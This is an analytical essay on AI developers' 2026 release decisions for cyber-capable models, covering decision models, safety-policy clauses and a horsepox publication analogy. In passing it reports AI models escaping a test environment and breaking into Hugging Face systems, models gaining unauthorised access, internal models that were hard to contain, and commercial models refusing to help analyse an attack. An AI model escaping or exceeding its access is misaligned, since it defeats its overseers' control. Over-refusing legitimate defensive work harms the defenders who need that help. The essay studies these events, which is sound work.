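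*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measured how well a model could exploit known flaws. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. That implies a gap of four or five months between them, but the uncertainty is large, with ranges of 3 to 13 months ahead for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. The models had looked closer at first because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

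Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

If the gap was four or five months, OpenAI could not have learned everything Anthropic knew by testing GPT-5.5. In that case, Anthropic's restraint was more useful to OpenAI as a warning about its next model than about GPT-5.5. The warning was useful only briefly, because in late June OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on one of the harder benchmarks, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need at least six months to catch up, and this result came less than three months later.

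### Altman's reading

In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, as 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reported. On a podcast that month, he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing the launch to threatening people with a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The $100 million was the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away, although it planned to charge partners once that ran out.

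Altman's two remarks are compatible, since he could believe the model was as powerful as Anthropic said and still think the company was exploiting people's fear of it. If OpenAI was already getting similar results in its own tests, it learned little from Anthropic's restraint about what such models could do, but it might still have learned something about how hard they were to make safe.

Altman also had a commercial reason to criticize Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* described OpenAI trying to win over Anthropic's frustrated customers that same week. But others shared his suspicion. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch with GPT-2's and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, but accepted that Anthropic's caution might be justified.

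### When holding back pays

The marketing theory can be made precise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a general release would go badly, and that it would lose L if this happened. Releasing now would bring in a profit of R. Announcing that the model is too dangerous to release would bring in M, through publicity and new customers. The developer holds back if

p × L + M > R

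which is the same as p > (R − M) / L. An outsider who sees the developer hold back learns only that p is above this figure.

Let R be $100 million and L be $1 billion, and suppose outsiders initially think p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30%, with an average of 15%.

| Commercial gain from holding back (M) | Developer holds back if p is above | Outsiders' average estimate of p after restraint | After a release |
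|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| $80 million | 2% | 16% | 1% |
| Over $100 million | Any value | 15% | No release occurs |

Holding back a release is a real warning if it costs the developer $100 million, but hardly a warning if it costs $20 million. The last column shows the opposite case, in which holding back is profitable. A developer that releases anyway must be very confident that the release is safe.

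In April 2026 Anthropic probably gave up less by holding back Mythos Preview than it would have at another time. It was short of computing power, and its customers were already running into usage limits and outages, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. Mythos Preview was also ahead of its competitors, so Anthropic was in less danger of losing customers while it waited. The publicity was valuable to a company that might soon be worth $800 billion.

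However, M depends on whether people believe the claim. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers and dozens of partners, including some competitors, and they could have exposed an exaggeration. A developer with an ordinary model would have gained much less from the same announcement, and might have embarrassed itself. So even if Anthropic partly wanted publicity, its restraint was good evidence that the model was unusually capable. It was weaker evidence that the company thought a general release would do serious harm. The 24-hour check in February is better evidence that Anthropic was worried about harm, since it delayed its own staff's work when there was no public audience to impress.

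On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that this was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted. The release doesn't settle the question. It fits the condition Anthropic had set in April, but it would also make sense if the company had spent two months building demand for its most expensive product, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models.

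### Why OpenAI restricted its own models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards. In May it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, though even they could not get help with certain tasks, such as writing malware. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* cited a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly as capable as Mythos Preview.

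This contradicted Anthropic's decision less than it appeared to. Anthropic had declined to make a general release without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI did not make one either. The companies disagreed about whether existing safeguards were good enough for a public version. By June, Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI.

OpenAI might have restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber because it had learned from Anthropic's caution, but there is no public sign of this. Altman's comments suggest otherwise, and he said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards after seeing what Anthropic published, but nobody outside the company could tell that from the release.

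OpenAI's own tests and its existing policy explain the decision better. Altman said the company had seen similar results in its own tests. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how dangerous a model can be before OpenAI must add safeguards or withhold it, existed well before Mythos Preview. The programme for vetted defenders also covered a version of the older GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had been giving trusted users more access than the public since GPT-2.

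By then, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House was urging Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI was signing up more defenders at the time, including government agencies, and nothing suggests that officials had told it to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials did intervene in OpenAI's next release, so government pressure is the best explanation for its restraint with that model, but not with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

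| OpenAI model | Access in 2026 | Best-documented reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Public version with safeguards; more permissive version for vetted defenders from May | Own tests and an existing policy |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved organisations at first, in June | A request from the US government |
| Astra | Delayed in August; in September, OpenAI announced a broad release with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers | Own tests |

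### How long a head start to give defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both let defenders use their most capable cyber models first. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt and colleagues ask how long such a head start should last. Their model has a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have the new AI model before the attacker does. It can choose zero weeks, which means a public release, or withhold the AI model from both for all 48 weeks of the period.

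The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users then take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has fewer steps. Each step has a fixed chance of success each week, and a better AI model raises that chance. Once the attacker is ready, it does damage every week, but less as more users install the fix.

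The laboratory's payoff is

defender's welfare − cost of delay × weeks the attacker waits

Landolt and colleagues could not observe the success rates directly, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They also had to assume how much loss delay causes. They tried a range of values and used 0.05 units a week for the main result, on a scale where a fully exposed flaw does one unit of damage a week.

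When both sides get Mythos Preview at once, the defender is little better off than when both have the much older GPT-4o (−13.2 instead of −13.8), and attacks become more frequent. Better AI speeds up both sides, but the attacker finishes its shorter list sooner. Having a better model than the attacker does help the defender. With two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this raises the defender's welfare by 3.5, while the laboratory loses 1.2 from the delay. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

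Some form of head start was the best choice in 95% of the simulations that varied the estimated success rates for Mythos Preview. The recommended length of 24 weeks is much less reliable, since it depends on the assumed cost of delay and on averages for how fast companies install fixes. Anthropic's actual gap of nine weeks is also hard to compare with that figure, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers. For those abilities, the head start may have continued after June.

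This model has only one laboratory, so no laboratory can learn from another. Every player knows all the success rates, so nobody has private evidence about the danger. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, and including it could change their answer a lot. Suppose a laboratory commits to 24 weeks and a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after four. The laboratory would lose 1.0 over the other 20 weeks without protecting anyone.

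The model does not include a rival, but one of its results suggests what a rival could infer. The bigger the jump in a new AI system's abilities, the longer the best head start, so a rival that saw a competitor plan a long one might conclude that the competitor had measured a big jump. But the best head start is also longer when a developer loses little by waiting. A laboratory that was short of computers, as Anthropic was, would therefore wait longer for reasons unrelated to danger.

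### The government steps in

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government forced it to suspend both for all customers. Two weeks later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, officials allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned a few days after that. On the day of the Mythos 5 decision, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered the model only to about 20 organisations that officials had approved. OpenAI said that this was temporary and that it did not want such government control to become normal.

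In late June, a third developer would have seen both leading companies restricting their best models. The same government had restricted both, so the developer should have counted the restrictions as a single warning, and officials had not published the evidence behind it. OpenAI itself judged from its tests that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its policy. That statement was a better guide to what OpenAI had found than the restriction was.

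### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. On 14 August, when the delay was already public, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it concluded that its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models. Altman said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued aims their developers did not intend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the two companies' positions "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious.

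OpenAI was delaying a major product shortly before it hoped to sell shares, so its restraint was costly and, by the formula above, deserved attention. But Anthropic could reasonably think that part of the problem was specific to Astra, and it had a great deal of evidence about its own models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gave OpenAI's decision the right weight.

That month, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not OpenAI's delay, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems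 during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident started a wider change in how the laboratories thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Drug companies reacted similarly to competitors' failed trials. An incident, like a failed trial, gives others details they can check against their own work. A competitor's decision to wait usually gives them fewer details, and it also increases the reward for going ahead. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone did not pause, it would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

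Fear of rivals works against restraint even among people who are worried. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said more senior employees were more concerned, but that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that thinks this way will read a rival's silence as a sign that the rival is catching up, not that it has seen something alarming.

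OpenAI's pause was short. On 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI now judged the model to have reached the critical level, and would limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic has since kept to the same pattern. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's current restricted model, which vetted security teams and life scientists can use. The public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

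### Models that nobody outside knows about

Anthropic's August risk report also mentioned a model called Model 2. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of the company's internal tasks, staff used it heavily, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Competitors were not supposed to know that Model 2 existed before the report, so they could not have taken Anthropic's decision about it into account.

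A decision can change a rival's estimate only if the rival sees something it would not have seen otherwise. When a company secretly withholds a dangerous model, its rivals see what they would have seen if it had never built one. In the opening example, a laboratory raised its estimate of the chance of harm from 25% to 47% because it knew that a competitor was withholding a similar model. If it had thought there was only a 5% chance that the competitor had such a model, the competitor's silence should have raised the estimate only to 25.5%. If it had never considered the possibility, the estimate would have stayed at 25%.

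Secrecy can therefore undo the benefit of having several careful developers. In the earlier example, knowing that four competitors had refrained lowered a developer's expected value of release from +0.50 to −0.54. If all four refrain in secret, the developer still expects +0.50 and releases. It could raise its release threshold to allow for refusals it can't see, but to do that well it would need to know how many competitors had reached the same point.

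Competitors also cannot tell why a model is unreleased just from knowing that it exists. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release. Anyone who assumed that the company was withholding it as too dangerous would have been wrong, or at least would have had no evidence.

Mills's report of 24 November partly revealed some hidden restraint. More than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some researchers thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

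This warning is more useful than Model 2 was to another developer with a similarly strong model, because the reason given is about danger. Public achievements also make it credible that such models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The two companies also train their models in similar ways, so their employees' fears are not independent evidence. Employees don't make the final decision either, and some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

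Outsiders learned little more from the companies' replies. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since the models responsible had not been released.

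One proposal under debate is to keep the most advanced models inside the companies permanently and sell only products built with them. This could prevent some misuse, but competitors would then rarely see a specific model held back for a specific reason. A company could still publish a system card for each model it withheld, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, if it was willing to show its rivals how far ahead it was.

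## What safety policies say about competitors' behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2026 release decisions under written safety policies whose rules can loosen if a competitor is careless. Anthropic's rules can also become stricter in limited circumstances when competitors are cautious, but for reasons of fair competition, not because that caution is evidence of danger. OpenAI's policy describes no effect of a competitor's caution.

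### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too.

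If another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the marginal risk section of OpenAI's policy allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

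Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's public summary opens by saying that the company "may adjust our requirements". The clause itself allows this only under certain conditions, but it has no provision for raising the requirements again if the competitor withdraws its model or improves its safeguards.

OpenAI's ordinary decisions also take competitors' releases into account. When an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' released models already pose. A model that a competitor has withheld therefore does not count.

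However, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model therefore doesn't fall below the threshold just because a competitor has since released an equally helpful one.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its models' growing abilities called for a broader approach. But the company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

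### Anthropic's conditional promises

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

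Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

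Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where this argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

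Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) includes an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

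Anthropic's promise to delay depends on what competitors can build, whether or not they release it. If a rival announced that it had built a highly capable model and was withholding it as too dangerous, Anthropic would no longer be in the lead, so the promise would lapse. This would happen even though the announcement gave Anthropic new evidence of danger.

Anthropic also intends to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If the rival in this example showed that it was meeting that standard, Anthropic might have to meet it too. This is the closest either company comes to a rule that makes its own decisions stricter when a competitor is cautious. But the reason for it is that caution puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage when competitors are also cautious. Some players in the simulated AI race may have matched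 a rival's safe choice for the same reason.

In the policy, Anthropic reserves the right to pause in other circumstances and promises to seriously consider doing so. Its staff could therefore treat a rival's restraint as a warning, but the policy doesn't require them to consider whether it is one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European Union

Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the protections described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's appendix also makes cooperation conditional. Competitors' precautions could strengthen Google's commitment without revealing anything about Google's model.

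Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, included marginal risk in its definition of danger. Its highest risk level was for models that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that was just as useful for the attack, Meta's model might no longer qualify, but a competitor's decision to hold back a model would not change the definition.

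The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model already on the market. The developer has to know a good deal about how the reference model works, so the reference will often be one of the developer's own models. A competitor's withheld model is not on the market, so it cannot serve as the reference.

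### What a one-sided rule does

In the earlier example, five developers each release if their own estimate is positive, and the true value is −1. The most optimistic estimate averages +0.16, and at least one developer releases in 58% of cases. If the other four then relax their standards enough to release as well, the most optimistic developer has effectively decided for all five.

In the cases where anyone releases, an average of 1.4 developers do so without this reaction, compared with all five when it occurs. If each extra release does a tenth as much harm as the first, the reaction raises total harm by about a third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this increase, but four developers who each judged only their own contribution might all decide that a tenth was too little to matter.

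The developers could also misread the evidence by counting the release as a sign of safety and ignoring the refusals. Suppose, as before, that the value of a release averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 before any tests. The table shows the correct expected value given only whether each developer's estimate was positive.

| Decisions taken into account | Expected value of release |
|---|---|
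| One developer released | +0.56 |
| One released and one held back | 0 |
| One released and four held back | −0.64 |
| All five held back | −1.27 |

A developer that has held back and notices only its rival's release becomes undecided about releasing. If it also counts the three others that held back, it should still think releasing is a mistake. These figures leave out other motives, which make both real refusals and real releases weaker evidence. A company may release because it needs the revenue, for example.

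A policy could correct for this by requiring staff to record both the competitors that have released a comparable model and those that have one but have held it back. OpenAI's group of leaders already does the first part when it reviews other companies' releases.

Developers still have good reason to treat releases and refusals differently. A release changes what attackers and defenders can do, whereas a refusal changes only what other developers should believe. OpenAI's clause concerns the first kind of change, so it can apply even if OpenAI thinks a rival's release was a terrible mistake, because OpenAI's own safeguards may now prevent less harm. A clause about marginal risk therefore has to cover releases and not refusals, but these policies are missing a matching rule about the evidence a refusal provides.

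### When withholding prevents little

In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued that advanced cyber abilities were unlikely to remain limited to a few leading American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Some measurements support this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites a July finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

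The paper's main contribution is an analysis of who would be delayed if a laboratory withheld an AI model. Its economic model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can steal an AI model or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available. Defenders are spread across many organisations and often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

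Attackers and defenders find substitutes at random times, at constant average rates. If λ is a group's rate per year, its chance of still having no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

In the paper's baseline, the yearly rate at which people find substitutes (λ) is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year without a release, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would expand defenders' access more. But it would expand opportunistic attackers' access most, because nearly all of them would otherwise have nothing comparable. A competitor's release helps people find substitutes faster, so withholding can achieve less.

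The paper compares four ways of handling the model. The best one depends partly on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do and how quickly sophisticated attackers would find substitutes. The benefits of wider access and the risk of a serious failure at a developer that controls access matter at least as much as the speed of substitution. The last column shows how often each option was best when the author varied thirteen of the assumptions together.

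| Conditions that favour the policy | Best policy | Share of 2,048 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Very little opportunistic misuse | Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |
| Moderate misuse | Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Higher misuse | Head start for selected defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Severe misuse, and sophisticated attackers slow to find substitutes | Controlled access through the developer | 18.3% |

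These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations when the assumptions could vary more widely, and in only 7.7% when their range was narrower. The conditions are more useful than the shares. For example, sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards from open weights, but the safeguards are still worthwhile if they deter enough casual misuse.

The results give some support to marginal-risk clauses. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and in 12.9% when they were fastest. But the level of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when such misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. A laboratory that relaxes its rules because hostile governments already have a similar model could therefore still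 do a lot of harm by giving its own model to everyone else.

Defenders' head starts also lose value as substitutes spread. In the baseline, selected defenders take an average of about five months to put protections in place. With a one-year head start, they finish before an attacker finds a substitute about 70% of the time. If competitors' releases doubled the rate at which attackers find substitutes, this would fall to 56%. Landolt and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks, which are built around thresholds, don't address who gets access first and for how long.

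Withholding capabilities can hinder defenders even when attackers already have what they need. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. This one incident doesn't show that open release is safer overall, but it illustrates a harm that a developer could miss by thinking only about attackers.

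The paper's model is less suited to the moment just after a competitor's release. In it, attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a public release gives both groups access at about the same time. It also has only one laboratory, which already has the AI system and cannot learn from others' decisions. A competitor's restraint therefore matters in the paper's model only because it makes substitutes harder to find. This makes withholding more effective, which is a reason for restraint separate from the evidence of danger.

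### The pressure to respond quickly

The time between one company's release and the next limits how much anyone can learn in between. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied the pressure to respond, using sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, so the pressure is probably weaker when the customers are large companies with long contracts.

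Comparable rival models arrive on the marketplace almost continuously, and an existing model loses share in the weeks after each arrival, even though its quality and price have not changed. How quickly it loses share also depends on what customers use the models for. A leading model's share of usage halves in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play.

OpenAI would have little time to properly apply its clause on lowering safeguards if it were losing customers quickly. It would have to test the competitor's safeguards, estimate how much its own change would add to the risk and prepare evidence for the public. Some kinds of misuse might not appear until later. If lowering its safeguards would speed up a competing release, OpenAI would be under the most pressure to finish this work when it had the least evidence.

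### Whether anyone has used the clauses

OpenAI is not publicly known to have lowered its requirements under the clause. Since it promised to announce any such change, its silence is some evidence that it has not made one. Outsiders would find it harder to detect a competitor's influence on the ordinary review of safeguards, which requires no separate announcement.

Anthropic wrote in the July version of its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, organises its discussion of misaligned models around claims about the company's own models and safeguards, for example that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely. That discussion argues that the risk is low in itself, rather than that competitors' models are just as risky.

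The best-documented effect of competitors on these policies is the change Anthropic made in February, when it gave up its commitment to pause because of what it expected other companies to do. The five developers in the example, by contrast, waited for someone to release. A company that relaxes its rules in anticipation is responding to its own forecast of what the least careful competitor will do. If other companies make the same forecast, they can all relax their rules before any of them has been careless.

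Both companies have nonetheless held back since then. In August, OpenAI stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It attributed this to the Hugging Face incident, its evidence about Astra and the rapid progress of its own research. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

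Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. If Anthropic believed that it alone had a highly capable model, its promise about what it would do when in the lead could have required a delay. It could also have paused voluntarily. The difference matters to competitors because a pause required by the promise would mean that Anthropic could not yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

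OpenAI has argued for rules that would apply to all developers. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laboratories to act together on the pace of development, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor the results. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubted that all the leading developers would easily agree. By 1 December OpenAI had proposed a series of capability thresholds, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. It left open where the first threshold should be and how developers would pass the check.

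Shared thresholds would also make it easier to tell why a competitor has paused, which laboratories often have to guess at present. If the competitor had stopped at a published threshold, the most likely explanation would be that it could not yet show its safeguards were good enough. A laboratory with a similar model would then know which of its own safeguards to check first.

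## Publishing dangerous findings: horsepox in 2018 and cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies mostly concern AI models, which a company can withdraw if it runs them on its own machines, but nobody can withdraw a published research finding. Scientists who withhold a finding also give up a publication that could have helped their careers.

In January 2018 a Canadian team published a paper on how it had made horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus. Other journals had declined the paper. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and that they would not publish their methods.

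### One willing journal

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially hold the virus. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but critics feared that a published method for making it would help someone make smallpox.

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made horsepox in 2016. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which hoped to sell it as a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Evans sat on the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees smallpox research, and he surprised its members that November by announcing that he had already made the virus. One member, the biologist Drew Endy, called it "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans replied that he had told another WHO group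 in 2015 that he was discussing a contract for such work.

Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had turned the team's paper down by August 2017, and predicted that it would probably appear anyway. PLOS ONE published it on 19 January 2018.

A month later, Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that the rest rightly leave alone. Even if 100 scientists are so careful that each has only a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

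Journals face a version of the same problem. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, pointed out that several journals might reject a paper as too dangerous, but only one has to accept it. If a harmful paper has a 30% chance of getting past any one journal, a team prepared to try five has an 83% chance of publishing it. Unlike a patient offered a kidney, an editor may not know that others have refused the paper.

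### Danger or lack of interest?

Two accounts of why journals rejected the horsepox paper mention its danger, but neither shows how much that counted compared with the paper's scientific interest. NPR reported that at least one of the journals had noted that the paper would raise biosecurity concerns. Gregory Koblentz, who directed a biodefence programme at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that other journals had rejected it at least partly because of these concerns.

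Leading journals reject most of what they receive, so a rejection without a reason is very weak evidence that a paper is dangerous. Suppose a journal rejects 90% of harmless papers because they aren't interesting enough, and 97% of harmful ones because its editors also notice most dangers. An unexplained rejection then raises a 50% chance of harm to only 52%. Suppose also that the editors reject 40% of harmful papers and 10% of harmless ones with a comment about biosecurity. A rejection with that comment raises the chance from 50% to 80%. The comment in the rejection letter was therefore potentially much stronger evidence than the rejection itself, although an editor who expects "concerns" may be worried about a public controversy rather than an epidemic.

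There is no public sign that PLOS gave the earlier refusals any weight. Its committee for research that others could misuse concluded unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the team had used known methods, the paper had no new information that would specifically enable someone to make smallpox, and the work might lead to better vaccines. A committee could reasonably consider these judgements about the paper itself better evidence than the opinion of another editor who may have looked at it briefly.

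But the committee's unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. The half-dozen or so members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, so their opinions weren't independent. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well. They asked no outside security experts for further advice because, McFadden told NPR, they thought they had enough expertise among themselves. Arturo Casadevall, the editor of another journal, objected that people who understand the science may still be unable to judge how others could misuse it. If all the members had this gap, adding more people with the same expertise would not have helped.

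Several outsiders wrote to the journal urging it not to publish. One letter asked it to hold back some details to leave time for a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the committee, saw the letters only a few days before publication and doubted that they would have changed his mind. PLOS has not published the committee's deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had already considered the same arguments.

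### The authors' defence

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans accepted that the same approach could work for smallpox. They argued that talented scientists could already learn what they needed from earlier publications, and that the work was still too hard for anyone without advanced training and facilities. They also thought such techniques could lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments.

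They obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper before publication. However, the details of those reviews aren't public, and Inglesby quotes Evans as saying that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the need to regulate some steps of the experiment.

In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said that many other scientists could have made a poxvirus and "don't need blueprints". This is an argument about marginal risk, like the one Gokaslan and Cohen made for publishing their copy of GPT-2. None of those scientists had done it, which Evans seems to have attributed to reluctance, since he told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet" and that his colleagues could now go forward.

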